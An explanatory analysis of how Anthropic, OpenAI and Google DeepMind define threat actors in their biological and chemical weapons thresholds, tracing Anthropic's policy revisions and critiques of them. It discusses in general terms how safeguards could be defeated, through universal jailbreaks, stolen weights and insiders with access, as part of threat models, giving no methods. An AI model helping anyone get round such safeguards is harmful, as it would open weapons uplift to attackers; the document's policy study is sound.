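# Who the worrying actor is: how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind redefined threat actors in their biological and chemical weapons thresholds

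## What does it mean for a capability threshold to name a threat actor?

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the precautions they will take when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds cover several risks, including cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Those for biological and chemical weapons, which some companies group with radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN, usually specify a threat actor, meaning the person, group or state whose misuse of the model the threshold addresses. The choice of actor matters because a model that greatly improves a chemistry student's chances of making a weapon may be useless to a government weapons program, which already has far more knowledge and resources. Since 2023 Anthropic,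 OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each changed the threat actor in their thresholds.

When a model meets a threshold, the company needs two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model, through trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and access checks. Security controls protect the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it not to refuse.

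Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a novice threshold, which covers people with basic technical training and known weapons, and an expert threshold, which covers well-funded teams and novel weapons. For models that meet the novice threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls, paid searches for weaknesses and security controls. For the expert threshold, it plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside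 analysis, lists the ASL-3 protections among the commitments that hold regardless of what competitors do.

OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has worked out what those should be. In biology and chemistry, High is mainly about novices and Critical mainly about experts. A company may also apply a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model meets the threshold, which is called precautionary activation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical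 cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. Cybersecurity, not biology, prompted the rewrite.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without mitigations. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches a CCL or TCL for misuse, Google builds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and releases the model externally only after an internal governance body accepts that risk. For a CCL, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and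 recommends a security level for the model's weights.

### The parts of a threshold

The threat actor is one of several parts of a capability threshold. CBRN-3, the novice threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, is a good example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong, includes it alongside thresholds from five other companies in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The table splits CBRN-3 into its parts and gives, for each one, an edit that would mean only a more capable model met the threshold.

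| Part | In CBRN-3 | An edit that would raise the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's skill | "basic STEM backgrounds" and no specialized expertise at the start | Depends on the other parts |
| Actor's resources | Funding and up to a year | No funding and one month |
| Weapon | Any CBRN weapon, known or novel | Novel weapons only |
| Severity of harm | No stated minimum | Only attacks that could kill thousands |
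| Degree of help | "significantly assist" | Enable reliable success from start to finish |
| Baseline | "2023-level online resources" | Whatever tools are freely available today |

A company could keep a threshold's wording about STEM backgrounds, change the rest, and end up with a threshold that hardly any model meets. Google's current CBRN levels, the CCL and the TCL, both refer to "low to medium resourced actors" and differ in the scale of the harm. Companies also set that scale very differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's expert threshold covers events at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions.

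The skill row has no simple entry because the direction depends on what counts as help. A less skilled actor needs a better model if the threshold requires the actor to succeed from start to finish, but if the model only has to add something, an expert is harder to help, since an expert already knows most of what a weak model could supply. The tiers that the Frontier Model Forum collected include both orderings. Microsoft put some assistance to a PhD-level expert with a known weapon at Medium, and help that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor at Critical, its top level. OpenAI put the novice at High and the expert at Critical. Part of the difference is vocabulary. Microsoft's "medium-skilled" actor has a STEM education, which is roughly what OpenAI means by a novice, and both companies place meaningful help to that person with a known weapon at High. So a company's move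 from "novices" to "experts", or back, does not by itself show whether its threshold became stricter.

The vaguest part of a threshold is how much help the model must give. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm that comes from the model. The Forum observes that every company qualifies it with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which developers must then interpret using their own judgment. Some companies also require reliability. Amazon's threshold, for instance, requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which is much more than getting useful answers.

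The baseline, meaning the tools the actor is assumed to have without the model, can matter as much as the actor. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with those of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. For a student who already has a free chatbot, a new model could be a small improvement over today's tools but a large one over those of 2021. The Forum notes that if the baseline is updated over time, each new model may add little to the one before it while the absolute level of ability keeps rising. It also notes that a fixed year may be too inflexible to track how risk changes over the long term, and it leaves the question open.

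### The person who misuses a model and the person who steals it

Security specialists usually use "threat actor" to mean someone who might steal a model's weights. Google distinguishes this person from the misuser most clearly, in its reasons for the security level it recommends at its CBRN threshold. It says a leak of the weights could be highly damaging because defenses against some CBRN threats are hard to build. But it also says the people who would gain the most uplift are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of what the research organization RAND calls OC3 groups, roughly organized cybercriminals and insiders. Google settles on "Security level 2+", a middling level that it adapted from RAND's scale.

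Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. It explained that the danger behind CBRN-3 involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, is more likely to lead to that than theft. The edit changed which thieves the security has to stop, but the misuser was still a person with a basic STEM background.

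A thief who posts the weights online gives the model to every novice who can download it. At the expert threshold, a single organization might plausibly both steal the weights and use them to build a weapon, because a team with the money and staff to develop a novel weapon may also be able to hire hackers. Anthropic therefore recommends that, at this threshold, the industry make even well-resourced and well-staffed groups unlikely to succeed using jailbreaks or stolen weights. It thinks this would probably require security near RAND's level 4, well above what Google recommends for actors with low to medium resources.

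### Novices, experts and states

Companies agree most about novices. The Forum found slight variations on one idea in all six frameworks: whether a model significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. It calls this "non-expert uplift" and reports full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. This is weaker evidence than it may sound because the Forum's own members wrote the six frameworks, although people from academia and government joined the discussions behind the brief. The idea also doesn't match every framework closely. Google's threshold at the time referred to a "low-resourced actor", which could include an expert biologist with no money.

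The case for a novice threshold is that far more people have an undergraduate science degree than have years of specialist laboratory experience, and a language model can supply part of what these graduates lack: specialized knowledge, help when a procedure fails, and step-by-step instruction. But lack of knowledge may not be what stops them, since a novice with perfect instructions still needs a laboratory and materials. The Forum accepts this and concludes that crossing the novice threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessment or safeguards. It does not treat the crossing as proof that an attack has become feasible.

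Experts are few and may already be able to make a known weapon, so the case for worrying about them rests on the new or more dangerous weapons a model could help them make. The Forum notes that several companies also consider it important to know when a model gives meaningful uplift to people with doctorates in the relevant field who seek a novel or highly dangerous weapon. OpenAI similarly expects attacks with known agents to become more likely and more frequent at its High threshold, while at Critical it fears a new kind of threat that could cause millions of deaths and against which society has few safeguards. Such an expert would ask questions much like those legitimate biologists ask every day, so filters strict enough to stop the rare dangerous expert will also hinder many harmless ones.

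States are a stranger choice, since a state weapons program already has specialists, laboratories and money. A model might still help it work faster or produce new designs, which are among the gains Anthropic listed in CBRN-4, the state-program threshold it used in 2025. A large program could also do far more damage than a lone graduate. It has the best chance of getting around a company's safeguards, either by stealing the weights or by having its own engineers adapt a model that anyone can download. For a company worried about states, securing its weights therefore matters more than filtering its public chatbot.

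### A worked example

How should a company weigh many weak attackers against a few strong ones? A crude way is to multiply three quantities:

*extra harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success*

Every number in the following table is invented. The last row measures harm in units of one successful novice attack, assuming that a successful expert attack does ten times as much harm.

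| Invented figures | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the model | 2% | 10% |
| Extra successes per year | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Extra harm per year | 0.019 | 0.05 |

Novices account for more of the extra successes, about one every 53 years compared with one every 200 years for expert teams. But expert teams account for more of the extra harm if an expert attack does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a novice attack, and nobody can estimate that ratio anywhere near that precisely.

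Which group gets the more "significant" uplift also depends on whether a company measures it as a ratio or in percentage points. In the same figures, the model multiplies the novices' chance of success by twenty and only doubles the experts', but the experts gain 5 percentage points and the novices 1.9.

The calculation holds fixed several things that a model might change. More people may attempt an attack once success looks possible. A model might also make each successful attack worse, which would increase the harm even if the success rate stayed the same. The calculation treats the two groups as separate, but a novice with money can recruit an expert, and a good enough model does some of the expert's work. It also leaves out safeguards, though a filter that stops most students may barely slow a determined team. Finally, an average treats one attack that kills a million people as equal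 to a thousand attacks that kill a thousand each, which is not how most people or governments think about catastrophe.

Tests of a model mainly help estimate how much it raises an attacker's chance of success, and they use stand-ins for the real task. Intelligence analysts and epidemiologists have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage each success would do, and they have very few past cases to work from. Two companies could therefore get identical test results, interpret them correctly, and still worry about different actors.

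## How did Anthropic come to name people with a STEM degree, and then state programs?

The first version of the RSP did not mention people with a STEM degree or state weapons programs in its definition of dangerous misuse. Anthropic added people with a STEM degree in October 2024 and state programs in March 2025. It explained why helping the first group would be dangerous but said very little about why it chose those actors over others. The table gives the key wording of the four versions from this period.

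| Version | Actor | What the model must do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "non-state attackers", as a forecast of who would come first | "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | ASL-3 |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "significantly help" them create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 |
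| 2.1 (March 2025) | Adds "moderately resourced state programs" | "substantially uplift" their weapons development | ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to describe |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | No change | No change | ASL-3 security no longer covers insiders with access to systems that process the weights |

### September 2023: non-state attackers

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach the next level, ASL-3, if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks (Anthropic, 2023). A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

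This definition is about the total risk and specifies no skill level. Anthropic listed three ways a model could add to that risk: "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". A model would have met the definition if it taught thousands of students to make a known weapon, or if it helped only a handful of specialists invent a new one.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy named an actor only in a forecast, and only by affiliation. Anthropic expected AI to raise the risk first "from use by non-state attackers", which, according to a footnote, included hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial espionage. It left out about ten non-state groups with state resources or backing, and said it would consider those groups, and states themselves, at higher levels. Both a lone undergraduate and a terrorist cell with three microbiologists counted as non-state attackers,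 although the microbiologists might learn nothing from a model that greatly improved the undergraduate's chances.

The footnote's list is strange for a passage about weapons, since hackers and industrial spies have no obvious use for a pathogen. It reads more like a list of people who might steal a model, and Anthropic used the same phrase in the same document for the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. In 2023, Anthropic seems to have still used one definition for both the people who might misuse a model and the people who might steal it.

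Anthropic had states in mind from the start. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave "terrorists or state actors" as examples of people who might misuse a model to create bioweapons, though it expected terrorists to benefit sooner.

The policy's appendix helps explain the missing skill level, because it shows that Anthropic had not yet chosen its actor when it published the policy. Anthropic planned to begin with threat models, working out "which actors, with what goals" might attempt which attack. It would then decide which abilities would raise the risk too far, and design the tests last. It was starting with biology, through a written report and a series of workshops with biosecurity experts. It warned that people disagreed about every layer of the problem, including which threat models were right.

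Anthropic offered only a guess about ASL-4. At that level, AI might be "the primary source of national security risk in a major area", such as biological weapons, or releasing a model without safeguards might cause millions of deaths. Neither criterion involves a particular actor, and Anthropic used neither in the threshold it eventually wrote. It had warned that the final version would probably look little like its guesses. But it did commit to defining ASL-4, including tests for early warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

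### October 2024: people with a STEM degree

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced its general definition with a narrower one. A model would meet the threshold if it significantly helped "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or acquire CBRN weapons and deploy them. An appendix specifies funding, a year of work and a 2023 baseline.

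The summary describes a novice getting help to make or acquire a weapon *and* deploy it, while the appendix describes help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could explain production very well but couldn't help with anything afterward would meet the appendix's wording but arguably not the summary's. Anthropic calls the appendix the full version, so its wording, which is easier to meet, presumably applies.

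Anthropic gave two reasons for requiring ASL-3 safeguards at this point. Many more people would be able to do this kind of damage, and the company had "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The second reason matters because a model that helps attackers might also help people who develop vaccines or watch for outbreaks. If defense improved as fast as attack, an increase in attackers might not lead to more deaths.

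This argument keeps only one of the three routes to catastrophe in the 2023 policy, the spread of existing capabilities to more people. The new wording omits the other two, lower costs and new methods of attack. A model that helped specialists design a worse weapon but added little for STEM graduates would have met the definition in version 1.0 but not the CBRN threshold in version 2.0. Such a model may have been unlikely, because general-purpose models tend to improve at easy and hard questions together. Anthropic also wrote that it was working on further thresholds, but for five and a half months its policy had no threshold for weapons experts.

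The argument from numbers also does not explain why the line falls at an undergraduate degree. It would work about as well for people with a master's degree, or for people who left school at eighteen, because both groups are large. In its changelog, Anthropic explained why it had demoted its threshold for self-replicating AI to a checkpoint, added a threshold for AI research, and decided to run its full tests every six months instead of every three, but it said nothing about the choice of actor for CBRN weapons. The closest thing to an explanation is a general statement in the policy that Anthropic chose the capabilities by drawing on commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, public research, other companies and internal discussion.

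In a footnote, Anthropic wrote, "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It added that it kept a private list of the CBRN abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and that it planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list private is sensible, because it would show an attacker which kinds of help are most useful. But it means that the phrase about STEM degrees is only the public part of the threshold, and Anthropic could add or remove abilities from the list without changing the published text.

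The novice in Anthropic's threshold is a beginner in weapons but may be skilled with AI, which makes the threshold easier for a model to meet. Anthropic said it would test versions of its models without safety training, because it assumed attackers might jailbreak or steal a model. It would also account for what a realistic attacker could add, such as further training, software that lets the model use tools, and expert prompting.

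Anthropic also changed the baseline, fixing it at 2023. In 2023 it had compared its models with the search engines and textbooks of the time, and said that a model might move down a level if defenses improved or dangerous information became easier to find. It excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, because counting them would let each company use the others' models to justify its own. The fixed baseline was a simpler way to exclude later chatbots, though Anthropic admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

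Version 2.0 mentions states only as actors that might steal the model. ASL-3 security had to stop state programs that used broad, untargeted techniques, but it did not have to stop those that specifically targeted Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with similar means. Anthropic justified leaving these out on the grounds that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". To confirm that, Anthropic needed some idea of what a meaningful increase would be for a state, and version 2.0 did not contain one.

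### March 2025: state programs

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic relabeled the existing novice threshold CBRN-3 and added a higher one, CBRN-4. A model would meet CBRN-4 if it could "substantially uplift" weapons development in "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example through "novel weapons design, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatic reduction in technical barriers". CBRN-4 remained the upper threshold until Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

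Anthropic said only that it expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 deployment and security standards, which it would describe in a future update. Its only detail about them was a note, in the row for its highest AI research threshold, that ASL-4 security would protect model weights against theft by states. That protection fits the new focus on state programs, because if a model could help a state's weapons program, Anthropic could no longer argue that theft by a state would do little harm.

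Anthropic said the revision was meant to clarify "which Capability Thresholds would require enhanced safeguards beyond our current ASL-3 standards", and its page of policy updates lists the whole revision under "minor updates". Anthropic did not explain there or in the changelog why the next actor after the science graduate should be a state. The table that justifies CBRN-3 by the number of new attackers has no matching sentence for CBRN-4. Two explanations seem likely. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would deal with states at higher levels, and its decision to leave targeted attacks by states out of ASL-3 security depended on states gaining little from the model. Both explanations are inferences, since Anthropic did not make either connection itself.

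The appendix defines CBRN-4 more exactly and describes a rather different actor. Anthropic wrote that it "currently" defined the threshold as enabling a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". In this definition, the state program is the benchmark for the team's capabilities. The team itself could belong to a small government or, equally, to a well-funded cult.

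The appendix's definition starts from less skilled people than the headline threshold suggests, and it requires a much larger improvement in what they can do. If a model saved an established state program a year of work, that could well count as "substantially accelerating existing processes" and so meet the headline threshold. The model would not meet the appendix's definition unless it could also bring a group of recent graduates close to the level of the best weapons scientists in the world. The definition also covers only biology, although the threshold is supposed to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. Although Anthropic had named state programs, the only measure it published was about junior biologists.

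### The promise to define the next level in advance

In the same update, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. It had already loosened that promise once, in version 2.0, by moving the deadline from before training to before deployment. Under that version, it would add thresholds for ASL-4 and check any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

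In version 2.1, Anthropic justified abandoning the promise altogether by arguing that defining each level ahead of time would make the policy needlessly complicated, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, in the same document, a model that could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would meet the AI research threshold numbered 4, which requires ASL-3 security, but Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4. A model might reach one threshold long before the other, so there may never be a single moment when it becomes "an ASL-4 model".

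Instead of the old promise, Anthropic said it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also said it would describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and always before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

That is a good reason for giving up levels, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the schedule. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the original promise was meant to ensure guardrails were ready for the next model. It could have kept to that without levels by publishing its tests for CBRN-4 before training a model that might meet CBRN-3. A company that writes its tests early does so before a valuable model depends on the result. Under the new promise, Anthropic could wait to describe ASL-4 safeguards until a model was about to need them.

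The change attracted attention on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day that the company had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete updated the article and replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked.

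Anthropic was right about the thresholds, since CBRN-4 had been public for seven weeks, but Obsolete was right about the tests. The word "quietly" fits Anthropic's updates page but not its changelog. In the changelog at the back of version 2.1, Anthropic stated plainly that it had decided not to maintain the commitment. In the shorter summary on the updates page, which far more people are likely to read, it mentioned only the commitment that replaced it.

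### May 2025: which thieves matter if the misuser is a novice?

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had covered theft by the company's own employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It applies to any insider who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

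Anthropic's case for the change depends on who it thinks will misuse the model. Put together from the changelog and from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it runs as follows:

1. The CBRN-3 threat comes from large numbers of novices using a model without its safeguards.
2. They need the model for a long time. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making these weapons takes knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to have bottlenecks. A model would mostly add to the risk through repeated help over a long process, so a single leaked answer matters little.
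3. They could get that kind of access through a universal jailbreak or through stolen weights, and Anthropic considers the jailbreak more likely.
4. Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they do not significantly affect the risk.

The argument would fail at its first step if the misuser were a state. A weapons program needs only one copy of the model for one team, and intelligence services have long used insiders effectively to obtain what they want. Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

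Even for novices, the argument compares only how likely theft and jailbreaks are, not how long the damage from each lasts. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the model. By its own account, such a copy would give a thief the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model requires. Theft could therefore be much rarer than jailbreaks and still account for a large share of the harm.

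The small number of insiders makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the consequences, because a single employee could post the weights online. Most thieves would probably rather sell a valuable model or keep it for themselves, but a stolen file can be copied again. As models become more valuable, more people will also have reasons to steal them that have nothing to do with weapons.

Critics also pointed out that outside hackers often get in through an employee's account. ASL-3 still has to stop organized cybercriminals, so it is hard to see how a company could be well protected against them while being exposed to anyone with an insider's access. Anthropic described controls that partly meet this objection and would also hinder a dishonest employee, whether or not the standard requires that. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification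 and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to remove a very large file unnoticed.

So Anthropic may have loosened its policy less in practice than the new wording allows. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic did not say in the policy how many employees count as sophisticated insiders.

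The timing of the change drew sharper criticism than the argument for it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed it, and some AI safety researchers objected that the company had relaxed the security standard just before it had to meet it. They suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might briefly have breached its own policy. The dates are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave equivalent protection, and Anthropic may have used some.

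Anthropic defended the substance of the change in its changelog but did not discuss the timing. It called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote" on its updates page. Its most direct public answer was its reply to Obsolete, which had asked more generally what a commitment is worth if a company can revise it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have to propose each change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Anthropic also has to update the public version of the policy before a change takes effect, but the procedure does not require it to wait between loosening a standard and relying on it.

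## Why did Anthropic replace state programs with a team that lacks a top specialist?

Anthropic changed the actor in its expert threshold twice in 2026. In February, it removed state programs and offered "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example instead. In May, it switched to a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of the world's leading specialists. The policy itself gave no reason for the first change, and Anthropic explained the second in only one line. Its first risk report and a post by the employee who led the rewrite suggest two explanations. Anthropic found the threat from novel weapons hard to define well enough to test, and the employee saw no realistic way to provide the security that a threshold about states implied.

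### February 2026: states leave the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. A model meets the second, the new expert threshold, if it can "significantly help threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" make or obtain weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have the potential for damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic stopped naming states, but a state program could still count as a threat actor because the expert-backed team is only an example.

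In the new table of thresholds, states appear only in the row about automated research. That row covers AI that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that affect the global balance of power. Anthropic lists weapons development among those fields, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets this threshold only if it could replace the company's entire research staff or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, so helping a state's weapons scientists would not count.

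Anthropic remained worried about states. The section on novel weapons in its February *Risk Report* (2026) cites a US State Department report on whether countries comply with arms control treaties. Anthropic's later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, reviewed an Anthropic report on misuse before its release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

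Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds in version 3.0 and did not explain why in the policy. It may have decided that materials are a bigger obstacle to those weapons than knowledge, but that is a guess.

Anthropic kept the novice threshold almost word for word. It still covers people with a basic technical background, but their weapons must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CBRN-3 set no minimum for the harm, so a weapon that could kill a hundred people would have counted in 2025 and may not count now. Anthropic doesn't put a number on the phrase, but elsewhere in the policy it says that "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". If Anthropic reads "catastrophic damages" the same way, the threshold is now much harder to meet.

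Anthropic also left out the appendix that had specified the novice's funding, time and baseline. It wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

### The scarce-expertise test

The expert threshold from version 3.0 lasted three months. In version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considers the lack of this expertise the main obstacle to developing such weapons now. Version 3.4, from July, contains the same wording.

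Anthropic then turns this into a test. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do everything from designing a weapon to deploying it, where the team would otherwise have had to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic fills in the terms in footnotes:

- The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programs. Anthropic says it is interested in teams that would be realistic for real attackers.
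- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapons must be able to cause events at least comparable to COVID-19.

The test in effect compares three hypothetical teams with the same money and the same recent graduates. The first has only 2023 AI and cannot finish the weapon. The second also has only 2023 AI but succeeds because it recruits a leading specialist. The third has the new model and no specialist. If the third team could also succeed, the model has substituted for the specialist and meets the threshold.

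The model has to cover every stage at which the graduates would have needed the specialist, but they can handle ordinary laboratory tasks themselves. A model that was brilliant at design but unreliable at a later stage would not meet the threshold, because the team would still need to hire someone. The word "functionally" presumably means that the model can achieve the same result without a specialist's judgment, for instance by trying many more ideas than a person would.

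Anthropic does not say why recruitment is the right thing to measure, but a plausible reason is that specialists are scarce. If only a few hundred people in the world have the necessary expertise, most groups that want such a weapon will never find one willing to help, and anyone they approach might report them. A model that does the specialist's job removes this obstacle for every group that can get access to it. This argument depends on the number of specialists, and Anthropic's "hundreds" could mean hundreds in total or hundreds for each kind of weapon. If the pool is larger, the model would only have to match less exceptional people.

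The 2026 team differs less from the 2025 version than the headline wording suggests. The detailed definition of CBRN-4 already described a team of junior biologists, and the new team also consists of people early in their careers. The standard of comparison changed more, from a world-class state program to a single recruit. By that measure, the model has to contribute less than in 2025.

### Did the bar rise or fall?

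Between versions 3.0 and 3.3, some parts of the threshold became easier for a model to meet and others became harder.

| Part | Version 3.0 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any threat actor, such as a "moderately resourced" team backed by experts | A "well-resourced" team without a top specialist | Unclear |
| Task | "Significantly help" the actor make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replace the specialist, so that the team can go from design to deployment | Higher |
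| Severity | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Lower |
| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 | Lower than with a baseline that moves each year |

The actor row is unclear because the change could lower or raise the bar. A richer team needs less help from the model to succeed, which lowers the bar. But the team in version 3.0 might have included a leading specialist, while under the new test the model has to make up for the lack of one, which would raise the bar.

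Two hypothetical models would get different results under version 3.0 and the current version. The first halves the time a state program needs to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. It would probably have met the threshold in version 3.0 because it significantly helps a threat actor. It would not meet the current threshold if it only sped up programs like this, which already employ top specialists. The second model lets a team of recent graduates make a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. It meets the current threshold but would have fallen short in version 3.0, because the harm is not "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

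Developers will probably build a model that saves experts time long before they build one that can replace them, so the bar probably rose in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the first document in which the company applied the new test, supports this. In it, Anthropic says that the model would give limited uplift to actors who cannot already develop such weapons, but that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up actors with existing expertise. That uncertainty would have been a problem under a threshold about significant help, but it has no bearing on whether the model can substitute for a specialist.

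Anthropic disagrees that it raised the threshold, and in the same system card calls the new wording "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It argues that its past reasons for judging models to be below the old threshold would also put them below the new one. This is a weak defense, because any model below a lower threshold is also below a higher one. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would have to argue that any model meeting the old wording would also meet the new wording. The two imaginary models suggest that this is false.

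Critics noticed the discrepancy within days. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic wrote in its own changelog that it "revises" the threshold. Mowshowitz called the new version a "strictly harder threshold to pass" and another weakening of the policy. Mowshowitz is right that this is a revision, but "strictly" overstates the change because the new version also lowers the requirement for severity.

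*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that the rewrite raises the bar, and it questions how Anthropic tested the model. Anthropic published the system card two days after the new threshold took effect. For biological weapons, it had run only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. It considered these tests enough because it judged the model no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already placed below the threshold. The post objects that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the tests, and doubts that Anthropic should have skipped new human evaluations when the threshold had changed.

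The first objection is fair, although Anthropic gave reasons for discounting both results. The second does not fit well with the post's own conclusion. If the threshold had only risen, a model previously found to be below it would still be below it. The better reason for testing again is that the threshold fell in one respect. Anthropic had previously asked about weapons far worse than COVID-19, and now had to consider weapons only as bad as COVID-19.

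### Is scarce expertise the right thing to measure?

Anthropic's only official reason for the revision was "to better track the threat model of concern". The February *Risk Report* helps explain that phrase. In it, Anthropic described the danger from novel weapons as "an inherently uncertain threat model" that was difficult to connect to tests of a model's abilities. The company had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of which kinds of AI help would matter most, but said it was working on them. The scarce-expertise test looks like the result of that work, although Anthropic has not said so.

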